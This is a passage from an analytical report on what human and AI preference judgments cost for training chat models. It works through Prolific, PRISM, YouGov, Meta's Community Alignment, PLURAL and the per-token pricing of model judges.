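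Language narrows the group further, because annotators of the science and code prompts had to skip any task that required fluency in a language other than English. The dataset therefore has no judgments from Korean engineers on Korean programming questions, although it has Korean samples on other subjects. Money alone wouldn't have filled this gap, because the developer would first have had to include such prompts.

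### When the narrowing is harmless

For many technical prompts, it may not matter that the judges are richer and better educated than the users. Whether a program crashes on an empty list doesn't depend on the judge's income or country, so competent developers anywhere should give the same verdict. A representative sample of the public would mostly add wrong answers. This argument is strongest when someone can check the verdict, for instance by running the code.

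The case for paying experts is weaker when both answers are correct and differ only in how they explain things. A doctor may prefer a precise, dense answer that a patient would struggle to follow. One remedy is to have doctors reject unsafe answers and patients choose among the rest. The doctors still have to check every answer, but the developer no longer mistakes their preferences for the patients'.

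Limiting the pool of judges to experts, even when it does no harm, uses money that could pay for a wider range of judges elsewhere. If 12 per cent of a developer's judgments come from experts at $38 each and the rest from crowdworkers at $1, the average judgment costs $5.44, and experts account for 84 per cent of the bill. Each expert judgment costs as much as 38 crowdworker judgments, so it makes sense to use experts only for prompts where their knowledge can change the verdict.

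## Pricing a census-quota survey panel: PRISM

Doctors can judge whether an answer about a drug is safe, but a developer has to ask the public how they would like it explained. A researcher can do this by recruiting people from a survey panel so that the sample matches the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Part of the PRISM dataset came from samples like this, and the published details are enough to work out what the judgments cost.

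At the rates Prolific now charges companies, a PRISM comparison costs about 55 pence, or 73 cents, before staff and model calls. Lambert puts ordinary judgments at a dollar or more. So for Britain and the United States, price alone doesn't explain why a developer would use whichever workers a vendor employs instead of a census-matched sample.

### What the participants did

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in November and December 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. All of them filled in a survey about their background, their use of chat models and how they thought a model should behave, and 1,396 went on to talk to some of the study's 21 models.

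The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. The participant wrote an opening message, up to four models answered it, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participant. The top-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each turn, which the participant rated in the same way. At the end, participants rated qualities such as factuality and wrote a few lines about what went well or badly.

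PRISM participants were not told what a good answer looks like, whereas Meta's annotators followed guidelines. Each PRISM score is therefore a person's own opinion, and the researchers can link it to that person's survey answers. PRISM also includes far more people than some larger datasets. In an early Anthropic dataset, 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback.

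### Pay per conversation and per comparison

Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which is £10.50 each and £15,750 for all 1,500. The true total was probably a little lower, as Kirk and colleagues put it at about £14,850 (£9.90 each, or 66 minutes' pay). Researchers on Prolific set the reward in advance, so people who take longer than expected don't automatically earn more, and the 104 who stopped early were due payment only for the survey. The figures below use £15,750 as an upper limit, and the lower total would reduce them all by about 6 per cent.

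The participants produced 8,011 conversations, which contain 27,172 interactions (one message and the models' answers to it) and 68,371 rated answers. Their pay works out to £1.97 per conversation, 58 pence per interaction and 23 pence per rated answer.

A comparison requires two rated answers. The cautious count includes only the pairs needed to fix the order, so each interaction yields one comparison fewer than it has answers. With 68,371 answers across 27,172 interactions, PRISM yields 68,371 − 27,172 = 41,199 comparisons, and pay comes to 38 pence per comparison. The total includes ties. It also includes many close judgments, because both answers in the later turns came from the same model and tended to be alike.

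Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because researchers can derive a ranking from them, which doesn't work in reverse. They later wondered whether they should have asked for rankings, or for both. One person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50, but researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only scores from the same person in the same interaction.

All these per-conversation figures include the cost of the survey. Assuming the survey took 15 of the 70 minutes, the conversations alone cost £1.54 each. A developer who wanted only comparisons could drop the written feedback. It could also drop much of the survey, because Prolific already has its members' age, sex and ethnicity and lets researchers download them. Asking each person for more conversations would spread the survey's cost over more judgments but add no new people.

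### Prolific's fee

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, universities and non-profits pay a fee of a third on top of participants' rewards, and companies pay 42.857 per cent. A company therefore pays $100 for every $70 that participants receive. Prolific's 30 per cent share of that bill matches the lower end of Sacra's estimate for Mercor. Some customers also pay VAT, but only on the fee.

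Applied to PRISM, today's rates give these prices:

| Unit | Number | Pay | Price to a university | Price to a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1,500 | £10.50 | £14.00 | £15.00 |
| Conversation | 8,011 | £1.97 | £2.62 | £2.81 |
| Interaction | 27,172 | £0.58 | £0.77 | £0.83 |
| Comparison | 41,199 | £0.38 | £0.51 | £0.55 |
| Rated answer | 68,371 | £0.23 | £0.31 | £0.33 |
| Whole dataset | | £15,750 | £21,000 | £22,500 |

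Prolific used to charge extra for census-matched samples. Cho (2019), in *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!*, announced the fee, which was to support recruiting people from niche groups. Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* describes lifting it temporarily when some studies were attracting very few men. Prolific now charges only its standard fee for these samples. If the surcharge still applied in late 2023, the table understates PRISM's cost. Participants in the British and American samples received just under half of the total pay, so a surcharge of 10 per cent of their pay would have added about £760.

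Prolific recommends paying at least £9 or $12 an hour, and at that exchange rate the company price of 55 pence is 73 cents. The price is low partly because PRISM paid exactly the recommended minimum. The texts were also short, with a typical message and two answers totaling about 190 words, half the length of a Llama 2 comparison. Participants needed no training, because there were no guidelines to learn.

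Model calls would add little to the price. The 68,371 answers averaged 89 words each, or about eight million tokens in total. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, generating them would cost about $120, plus a charge for processing the earlier conversation. The researchers had grants and free credits from several AI companies to cover such expenses.

Staff time would add far more. The team built its own website for the conversations, obtained ethical approval, and checked by hand how to group 264 descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. If this work had cost £50,000, an invented figure, it would have added £1.21 to the cost of each comparison and brought the university's total to £1.72. Because this cost is fixed, it would add much less per comparison in a larger dataset.

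### How Prolific fills a census quota

For its standard sample, Prolific divides people into five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which makes 50 subgroups. It first gives every subgroup one place, then shares out the remaining places according to the census. Within a subgroup, places mostly go to whoever claims them first.

Prolific guarantees each group at least one place, which gives tiny groups far too much weight in a small sample. A group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population has a proportional share of 0.6 places in a sample of 300. Prolific rounds this up to one, so one person represents the whole group. In a sample of 100, the guaranteed places would take up half the sample. Prolific's minimum is 300, so Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places in each country. They call this the minimum for a "statistical guarantee of representativeness", which is too strong,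 because the quotas control three traits among people who chose to join Prolific and can't guarantee anything about the rest of the population.

A sample usually takes two to four days to fill. If places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can ask Prolific to drop the age limits on them, so that a place meant for an Asian woman aged 28 to 37 can go to an Asian woman of any age. Prolific says the final sample usually meets at least 95 per cent of its requirements, but it counts each person's age, sex and ethnicity as separate requirements. A sample of 1,000 that is missing 100 older people would still meet 96.7 per cent of them if the replacements matched on sex and ethnicity.

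Prolific also caps the size of a standard sample, currently at 5,000 people for a British one and 4,500 for an American one. If a company filled both and everyone did a session like PRISM's, it would get about 260,000 comparisons for £142,500, or $190,000. That is at the low end of the range that developers use for training, and every judgment would come from Britain or the United States.

### What it took to match the census

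PRISM's census samples had 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK, 127 more in total than planned, but they still did not match the census. Two cyberattacks on the website interrupted some participants, and Prolific gave their places to others. When the interrupted participants came back to finish, the researchers paid everyone, which added about £1,300 to the study's cost.

Kirk and colleagues compared these samples with the census and found too many white and middle-aged people in the American one and too few people over 65 in the British one. Prolific's oldest bracket now starts at 55, so a developer who wants pensioners' judgments can't rely on the standard quota to recruit them.

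To match the census more closely, the researchers drew smaller samples of their participants. They first left out anyone who hadn't given their demographic details or who had an uneven set of conversations. They also left out non-binary participants, because the census figures had no matching category. Then they dropped people from over-represented groups. This left 230 Americans and 243 Britons, with some groups' shares still differing from the census by up to about seven percentage points.

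Matching the two samples to the census kept only 65 per cent of the people in them, so the company price per person rises from £15 to about £23. A developer pays the extra only if they want the census-matched subset. The other participants' ratings are still valid preferences. A developer could use them to train a reward model, or keep more of them by weighting the groups instead of dropping people.

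### Outside Britain and the United States

Prolific still offers census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States. Other countries have much smaller pools. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues counted 100,585 fluent English speakers on Prolific who lived in their country of birth, and 70 per cent of them were in Britain or the United States.

The researchers ran 33 studies, two of them with census quotas. In the other 31, they set the number of places so that world regions would be more equally represented, offered at most 100 places in any country, and balanced men and women where they could, but otherwise took whoever was available.

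| Study | Eligible people on Prolific | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 33,678 | 341 |
| South Africa | 6,584 | 88 |
| Mexico | 1,943 | 69 |
| Chile | 416 | 65 |
| Israel | 272 | 61 |
| Asia, in a single study | 32 | 18 |

South Africa accounted for the entire eligible pool in Africa. In Asia, Prolific had 196 fluent English speakers, but only 32 lived in their country of birth, a requirement the researchers set to avoid recruiting expatriates. No participant reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil.

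Money had little to do with this gap. The 18 people in the Asian study were each paid the same as everyone else, about £178 for the whole group, and the researchers could have paid all 32 for about £317. Higher pay might draw new members to a panel over several months, but a developer who needs Indian opinions next week would have to recruit participants elsewhere.

### Opt-in and probability-based panels

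Prolific is an opt-in panel, whose members found it and signed up. A probability-based panel draws random addresses or telephone numbers and invites the people there to join. Pew Research Center notes that the chance of selecting each address or number is therefore known, although nobody knows how likely the people selected are to join. APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides from an American public policy association, lists KnowledgePanel and AmeriSpeak as more expensive but representative. It describes panels such as Dynata and YouGov, which surveyed 15,000 people for the Community Alignment dataset, as cheap and fast but less accurate.

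*Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* (Herman, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024) reports the cost of running nearly the same questionnaire on KnowledgePanel and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an opt-in marketplace for small online jobs. KnowledgePanel cost $236,178 for 4,134 usable respondents, or $57 each. Mechanical Turk cost $27,146 for 6,750, or $4 each. Both totals probably include a second questionnaire for people with back pain and its follow-ups, so a single short survey would cost less.

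Mechanical Turk, the cheaper option, took more work and produced more bad data. Herman's team spent 26.7 working days on the Mechanical Turk survey and 7.8 on the KnowledgePanel one. They also asked respondents about two made-up illnesses, and 14.4 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group claimed to have at least one, compared with 0.5 per cent on KnowledgePanel. If the researchers' time costs $500 a day and they discard everyone who claimed a made-up illness, the prices become about $7 for Mechanical Turk and $58 for KnowledgePanel. KnowledgePanel is then eight times as expensive instead of fourteen.

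The samples also differed in education. After the researchers removed respondents who reported made-up illnesses, 33 per cent of KnowledgePanel's sample had no education beyond high school, close to the national 39 per cent, but only 8 per cent of Mechanical Turk's did. Weighting brought the Mechanical Turk sample roughly in line with the national population, but only because the researchers let one person count up to 30 times as much as an average respondent. KnowledgePanel's highest weight was 2.8. With a weight of 30, one careless person can noticeably shift the result for a small group.

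A PRISM comparison costs 73 cents on Prolific and would cost much more on a panel like KnowledgePanel. At $57 per person and 27 comparisons per participant, each comparison would cost about $2. That assumes a 70-minute PRISM session costs no more than Herman's survey, whose main part took KnowledgePanel members a median of ten minutes. If the price rose in proportion to the time, each comparison would cost nearly $15. The real price would probably be somewhere in between.

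Paying more for a nationally representative sample can change the answers. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports on a 2024 survey given to both Prolific participants and a nationally representative sample. The Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. It also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw lower risks. A developer could add quotas for education and politics, but people who volunteer for online studies may still differ from other people in ways that no quota measures.

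### Why rare groups cost more

To find members of a small group, a researcher usually has to question many people who don't belong to it. Herman and colleagues asked everyone about their general health partly to find those with back pain, and 1,531 KnowledgePanel members completed the back pain questionnaire. Dividing the bill among only those people gives $154 each, compared with $57 for everyone surveyed, even though more than a third of the panel qualified. The $154 overstates the cost of finding them, because the researchers also had a use for the general survey.

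Finding someone from a group that makes up one per cent of a pool can cost more than interviewing them. Suppose a developer pays each person 15 pence to answer a few screening questions, or about 21 pence including Prolific's fee. It has to screen 100 people to find one member of the group, which costs about £21, and then pay £15 for a session like PRISM's. If the group makes up only 0.1 per cent of the pool, finding each member costs £214.

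Prolific avoids much of this expense by asking members about themselves in advance and letting customers select on those answers for free. The developer then has to wait longer, since few members of a small group are online on any given day, and can't combine most of these filters with a census-matched sample. A bigger census sample is a poor substitute, because it would need 50,000 people, ten times Prolific's British maximum, to include 100 from a group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population.

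### Who is still missing from PRISM

PRISM's participants still differ from the world's population, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. About 65 per cent are white, 59 per cent have a degree, and almost all the text is in English. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer because the website didn't work on phones, so higher pay could not have brought in people who only go online by phone.

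The dataset is also too small to represent many combinations of traits. The census-matched quota for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 of a person, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 in the dataset. The researchers warn that groups such as "Middle East" can mislead, because 94 per cent of its members were from Israel. They add that matching a sample to the census on age, sex and ethnicity makes it smaller, and so less likely to be representative in income, education or politics.

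Small samples also weaken some of PRISM's most striking results. The model llama-7b ranked seven places lower among the 60 participants born in Asia than among all participants. But PRISM found that even random groups of 100 produced very noisy rankings, so the drop may reflect who happened to take part.

The American sample gives better evidence that it matters whom a developer asks. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of participants, let each group choose its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Models chosen by 100 white people suited the population as a whole at least as well as models chosen by 100 people from the full sample, but they suited non-white people worse. A developer looking only at the average rating would have seen no reason to pay for the more diverse sample.

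## Pricing a balanced sample hired through a vendor: Community Alignment

PRISM's census quotas covered only Britain and the United States. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta later collected judgments in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team recruited people through a YouGov panel to measure what people prefer, and through a labelling vendor to build a training dataset called Community Alignment. Because the same team used both sources in the same five countries, it is easier to see what each is good for.

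The vendor charged $28 to $90 an hour, well above PRISM's rates. Its first sample still fell short of the team's targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education.

### Why the larger sample wasn't the training set

YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries to match the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. The Meta team prepared 60 everyday prompts, each with four short answers written by its model Llama 3.3 70B. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the model's default. For a wedding speech, the three suggestions were to honour the community that had supported the couple, to share the speaker's own perspective, or to do both. Each participant chose the best answer to 20 randomly selected prompts, for a total of 15,000 × 20 = 300,000 choices.

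Community Alignment has 233,319 judgments, fewer than the survey, but is much more useful for training. About 5,000 people judged each survey prompt, 1,000 per country, which is enough to estimate an answer's popularity in one country to within about three percentage points. But the survey contains only 240 different answers, so a reward model would be trained on the same few texts thousands of times and learn little about how to score a poem or tax advice. Community Alignment has 33,099 different opening messages and about 120,000 different follow-ups.

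The same 15,000 people could have made the same number of choices on 30,000 prompts instead of 60, with ten people judging each prompt. Translation would then have been expensive, because professional translators put the survey's prompts and answers into four other languages. The four wedding-speech answers total about 250 words. At an illustrative 10 cents a word, translating 60 sets of that length into four languages costs $6,000, and translating 30,000 sets costs $3 million. A developer could avoid this cost by having the model write its answers directly in each language, as Meta did for Community Alignment.

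YouGov's bill isn't public. Reading 250 words takes about a minute, so 20 choices might take 25 minutes. On Prolific, a company pays about $17 an hour at the recommended minimum reward. If YouGov charged the same, each participant would cost about $7 and each choice about 36 cents. The whole survey would cost about $107,000, before translation and staff.

### What the vendor's annotators did

The vendor supplied 3,603 annotators, who held an average of 25 conversations each. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at every turn the annotator chose the best of four answers and then wrote the next message. The team supplied the opening message in 62,295 of the 90,256 conversations, and annotators wrote their own in the rest.

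Community Alignment asked its annotators, like PRISM's participants, to rely only on their own opinions. It used PRISM's wording to encourage them to talk about something important to them, such as religion, family or politics.

Each choice yields three pairs, so the 233,319 comparisons contain about 700,000 pairs. In 2,582 cases, ten or more people judged the same answers. This repetition took at least 25,820 comparisons, but it lets a developer see how people disagree about identical answers. If only one person judges the answers to each prompt, the developer can't tell whether two verdicts differ because of the people or because of the prompts.

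### An hourly rate with two possible meanings

The rate ranges from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's education and country. It is unclear whether this is what annotators received or what the vendor charged. Zhang and colleagues write that annotators were "paid" the rate, but also that the vendor set it, and they don't say whether it includes the vendor's share.

If the hourly rates are what annotators were paid, a Brazilian annotator earned at least 14 times the average for data workers in Brazil, which Dias puts at under $2 an hour. The rates therefore look more like what a vendor bills. If they are, and the vendor kept 35 per cent, annotators received about $18 to $59 an hour. If the rates are pay and the vendor kept the same share of the bill, the bill would have been $43 to $138 an hour.

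Meta's lowest rate is more than twice the roughly $12 that PRISM's participants earned, and more than 1.5 times the $17 that a company would pay for their time.

With no published time per comparison, the cost depends on an assumption about how long the work took:

| Assumption | Per comparison | Per pair, at three pairs each | All 233,319 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes at $28 an hour | $0.93 | $0.31 | $218,000 |
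| 5 minutes at $28 an hour | $2.33 | $0.78 | $544,000 |
| 2 minutes at $90 an hour | $3.00 | $1.00 | $700,000 |
| 5 minutes at $90 an hour | $7.50 | $2.50 | $1,750,000 |

The $90 rows are almost certainly too high, because they put every annotator in the most expensive category. More than half of the annotators lived in India or Brazil, where rates were probably lower. But two minutes per comparison may be too short. Four minutes at $40 an hour would cost $2.67 per comparison and $622,000 in total. If the rates are what annotators were paid, adding the vendor's share would raise the range to between $335,000 and $2.7 million.

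The closest equivalent in PRISM is one turn with two to four rated answers, which costs a company about $1.10. Community Alignment would therefore cost slightly less in the lowest case and nearly seven times as much in the highest.

Annotators spent some of their time on things other than choosing, such as waiting for answers, which the instructions warned could take a few minutes to appear. At $28 an hour, two minutes of paid waiting costs 93 cents, as much as an entire comparison in the cheapest case. Faster software might therefore save a developer more than a lower wage would.

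Annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing. In an earlier version of the dataset, the explanations averaged 53 words. Someone who types 25 words a minute would need about two minutes to write one. Because fewer than half of the choices have an explanation, this adds nearly a minute to the average comparison, or 43 cents at $28 an hour. A developer who wants only the choices could ask for fewer explanations, but Meta also used them to catch careless work.

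### Training thousands of people

Every annotator first had to complete ten practice conversations. They then held an average of 25 conversations each, so practice added about 40 per cent to the work, assuming the published dataset excludes it. If the vendor billed practice at the normal rate, the cost per comparison would rise from $0.93 to $1.31 at the bottom of the range, and from $7.50 to $10.50 at the top.

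This is a disadvantage of using many different people. If 360 annotators had held 250 conversations each, the dataset would be the same size and practice would have added only 4 per cent, but the dataset would contain preferences from a tenth as many people.

About one in eleven practice tasks was an attention test, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for an essay for a school science project might get one essay, a recipe, a joke and an answer about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more tests.

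Annotators worked in queues of 500 people from one country and language, and each queue as a whole had to pass 85 per cent of its attention tests before it could start the real work. Auditors also read a sample of the written explanations, at least 85 per cent of which had to be of medium or high quality. Careful annotators may therefore have had to wait for careless ones, though Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this delayed the project.

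The team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks, some for copying text or apparently using AI to write their explanations. If 350 people left right after practice, their work would have cost between $8,400 and $68,000, not counting the auditors' time and Meta's custom software.

### What balance cost

The team gave the vendor target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity. When the first round missed these targets, the team ran a second round aimed at under-represented groups. It then selected a subset of annotators in each country balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Together, these subsets contain 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators.

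| Country | All annotators | Balanced subset | Share kept | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 82% | 1.22 |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 65% | 1.54 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 55% | 1.83 |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 52% | 1.92 |
| France | 505 | 225 | 45% | 2.24 |
| All five | 3,603 | 2,215 | 61% | 1.63 |

A developer who uses only the balanced subsets pays 1.63 times as much per comparison, if the people in those subsets made about as many comparisons as everyone else. This raises the cost per comparison from $0.93–$7.50 to $1.52–$12.20, before the cost of practice. PRISM's researchers kept a similar share of their census samples, 65 per cent, although they used a panel with quotas.

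Recruiting more people from scarce groups can be much cheaper than dropping people from common ones. If a sample has 70 men and 30 women, a subset with equal numbers can hold only 60 people. Adding 20 women raises it to 100, because 20 of the surplus men become usable too. Meta's sample seems to have grown in a similar way. An earlier version of the paper lists 3,196 annotators, with 1,100 people in balanced subsets for the United States, India and Brazil. The later version has 407 more annotators, but the subsets for those three countries grew by 600. The team may also have changed how it selected people, so the added annotators may not explain the whole increase.

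The sample is also "balanced" in a narrower sense than a census sample, because Meta's targets for age, gender and education described people who use generative AI, not the whole population. Two-thirds of the balanced Indian subset are aged 18 to 34, and only 6 per cent are 55 or older. A developer may reasonably want to represent its users, but this approach gives little weight to people who might start using chat models if the models suited them better.

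The balanced subsets match their targets to within five percentage points, except for people aged 55 and over in France and Italy, where the team allowed ten. The team had planned to balance on education too, but the subsets don't. Among the American annotators, 77 per cent had completed at least a post-secondary course, and the share in the balanced subset is almost the same.

### People the hourly rate didn't bring in

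The vendor could usually invite people who matched the targets, but struggled to get them to complete the work because of limited availability, limited interest or the complexity of the task. In India, 69 per cent of those who took part were men. Higher pay might have persuaded more women to join, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test different rates, so we can't tell how many.

Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, and many needed help by video call. This help may not cost much. If an annotator needs half an hour of a support worker's time, at a cost of $25, that adds about 38 cents to each of the 65 comparisons an average annotator makes. Simpler software would help everyone, but someone has to find out what confuses older users before hiring thousands of people.

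The vendor also required some proficiency in English, even though annotators in France, Italy and Brazil compared answers in their own languages. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them. So Brazilians who speak only Portuguese couldn't take part at any hourly rate. Translating the instructions would cost very little, but hiring auditors who read Portuguese, Hindi, French and Italian would cost more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the English requirement may also have made it harder to recruit people with less education.

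The YouGov survey suggests that many of these people can be recruited. It included people of all education levels in the same five countries. Participants read everything in their own language, and half of those in India chose Hindi. But their task was shorter and simpler, so their participation doesn't prove that they would have completed 25 conversations.

India, France and Italy publish little or no official data on ethnicity, so the team instead set targets for language group in India, immigration status in France and nationality in Italy. A French sample can match the national share of immigrants and still include hardly any French-born children of immigrants, and a larger budget wouldn't supply the missing statistics.

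### Comparing answers that are nearly the same

A diverse group of judges is worth paying for only if the answers differ in ways the judges might disagree about. To check this, the Meta team scored the YouGov participants' choices on two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

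The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41 per cent of the people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales.

The 41 per cent figure leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, so it doesn't mean that the other 59 per cent dislike what chat models write. Participants picked the default 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 per cent in Italy, 51 per cent in France, 45 per cent in Brazil and 35 per cent in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other answers, which gave that side two options out of four. Including them would probably raise the figure.

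The exclusion also raised the cost of each choice used in the main result. Participants chose the default about half the time, and only 70 per cent of the prompts concerned these two scales. If the default was equally popular on all prompts, about 107,000 of the 300,000 choices contributed to that result, at 2.8 times the average cost per choice.

On both scales, people differed widely within each country, but the five countries looked similar overall. A developer with a small budget might therefore capture much of the disagreement over everyday prompts by sampling a wide range of people in one country. This may not hold for abortion or religion, because the survey deliberately used ordinary requests. Even on these prompts, the default answer's popularity differed considerably between Americans and Indians.

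### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness, or by running several models. The answers may differ in wording but express the same values. When the researchers told GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A person choosing among them could not show a preference for telling the user to get back to work, or for saying that rest matters more than productivity.

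Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. They ask one model to write all four answers together and to make them represent diverse values. One of GPT-4o's answers then suggested talking through the task, while another said that life isn't all about productivity.

On average across the models, 15 per cent of the sets of four contained a traditional answer with ordinary sampling, and 60 per cent did with negatively correlated sampling. For survival values, the share rose from 30 to 53 per cent. If a comparison costs $1 and a developer wants to know who prefers traditional answers, each set that includes one costs an average of $6.67 with ordinary sampling and $1.67 with negatively correlated sampling. This saving comes from changing a few words in the request to the model, and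 it is larger than most developers could achieve by finding a cheaper vendor.

The researchers also tested whether a model could learn from the more varied answers. They built three datasets from opening messages in PRISM, one with ordinary samples from Llama, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated samples from Llama. An AI judge chose the answer in each set of answers that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. They measured how often each trained model's answers fitted the value better than the untrained model's, so 50 per cent would mean no change.

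For traditional values, direct preference optimisation gave a small Llama model a score of 49 per cent when it was trained on Llama's ordinary samples, 56 per cent with PRISM's answers and 81 per cent with the negatively correlated samples. Asking one model for variety therefore worked much better than using PRISM's 21 models. But when the researchers showed the small model ten examples instead of training it, the negatively correlated samples gave a lower score for survival values than PRISM's answers did, 43 per cent against 49 per cent.

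The same kind of judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference when the answers differ enough. Real people are less consistent and care about accuracy and style as well as values, so a developer shouldn't expect gains this large from human judgments.

Negatively correlated answers are also less like a model's usual answers, so a reward model trained only on them may score ordinary answers less accurately. Community Alignment partly addresses this by including a default answer in the first turn of each conversation, but not in later turns. A developer could buy most of its comparisons on ordinary answers and use deliberately varied answers for prompts where people's values are likely to differ.

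### Using an existing survey instead

The variety of answers in Community Alignment doesn't make up for the countries it leaves out. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, criticise it for covering only three non-Western countries, but at most two of its countries, Brazil and India, could count as non-Western. They also argue that its judgments concern general answers from a chat model and don't isolate the cultural values behind people's choices.

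The Integrated Values Survey has responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries, with nationally representative samples. Language models turned the responses of 100 people in each of 20 of those countries into about 500,000 comparisons. A model received a person's demographic details and survey responses, generated a dilemma, and wrote one answer that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. The original survey's budget had already covered interviewers, translation and sampling, so the main cost of adding another of its countries is more model calls.

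However, nobody in those countries compared the two answers. The method assumes that what people tell an interviewer about family or authority predicts which chat reply they would choose. The YouGov results are a reason for caution, because scales that separate countries in the World Values Survey barely separated them on everyday prompts.

Agarwal and colleagues found that models trained on PLURAL came closer to national value profiles, with errors up to 27.7 per cent lower than those of strong alternatives. Those profiles come from a separate study of middle managers, who may not be typical of their countries. The researchers also paid 176 people on Prolific in India, Brazil and Japan $8 an hour to say which answers were more typical of their country's values. They had also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific didn't have enough participants there to evaluate them.

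## Pricing AI feedback

A developer who can't recruit enough people can have a language model compare the answers instead. At list prices in autumn 2026, an AI judgment costs between 0.06 cents and about 33 cents, depending mainly on the model and how much it writes before giving a verdict. A typical AI judgment costs about a cent, roughly a hundredth of Lambert's minimum for a human one.

### How a model judges two answers

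The developer sends the model instructions, the user's message and two answers, and asks which answer is better. Lee and colleagues tried short instructions that did little more than ask for the better summary, and long ones that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like a guide for human annotators.

The instructions can also include principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles and a model picks the answer that better fits one drawn from the list. Lambert explains that with earlier models, developers could get the verdict by checking whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word. Now the model more commonly explains its reasoning before it chooses, so each judgment takes more text and costs more.

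The order of the answers can change an AI judge's verdict, an effect known as position bias. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google models, judge pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18 per cent of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56 per cent, nearly always picking the second.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose the model gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better when A comes first, but 40 per cent when B comes first. The average is 55 per cent, a slight preference for A. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on these averages, so it could learn that some verdicts were nearly ties.

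A developer who can see only a model's written verdicts might discard every pair where the two runs disagree. This multiplies the cost of each remaining judgment by 1.22 for the largest model, whose runs disagree on 18 per cent of pairs, and by 2.27 for the smallest, whose runs disagree on 56 per cent. The increase cancels part of the saving from using a small model. Running each pair once, with the answers in random order, halves the cost but makes individual verdicts less reliable because of position bias.

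### The token formula

Providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and output tokens cost more than input tokens:

cost per AI judgment = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

In 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used averaged 830 tokens, and the model's explanation averaged 61:

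2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI judgment costs about six cents at GPT-4 prices, less than a tenth of its 67-cent estimate for a human judgment. Nobody paid the six cents, because the summaries were judged by PaLM 2. The estimate is also low for the method used, in which the model wrote an explanation and then received the prompt and explanation again to give its verdict. If a provider charged the full price for that second reading, each judgment would cost about 11 cents.

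### Cheaper methods from 2023

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported a cost of $6 per 1,000 AI judgments, or 0.6 cents each. They used several models and put more than one comparison in some requests to avoid paying for the instructions every time. This probably explains much of the difference from Lee's six cents.

Dubois and colleagues say their AI judgments were 50 times cheaper than human ones. They paid crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk a median of $21 an hour, and labelling about 10,000 pairs cost $3,000, or 30 cents a pair. At that wage, 30 cents buys 51 seconds of work, so the crowdworkers were judging short answers quickly. The cost ratio would be larger for work that takes people longer. A second version of the AI judge, used to test finished models, cost $12 per 1,000 judgments, 25 times less than human judgments.

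Training on human judgments produced a better model than training on AI judgments. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare answers from several models with those of an older OpenAI model. People preferred the model trained on human judgments 55 per cent of the time, the one trained on the verdicts of a single GPT-4 judge 50 per cent, and the starting model, which had no preference training, 44 per cent. AI feedback therefore achieved about half the improvement that human feedback did. That might be enough for a team with $100 to spend, but probably not for a company with millions of users.

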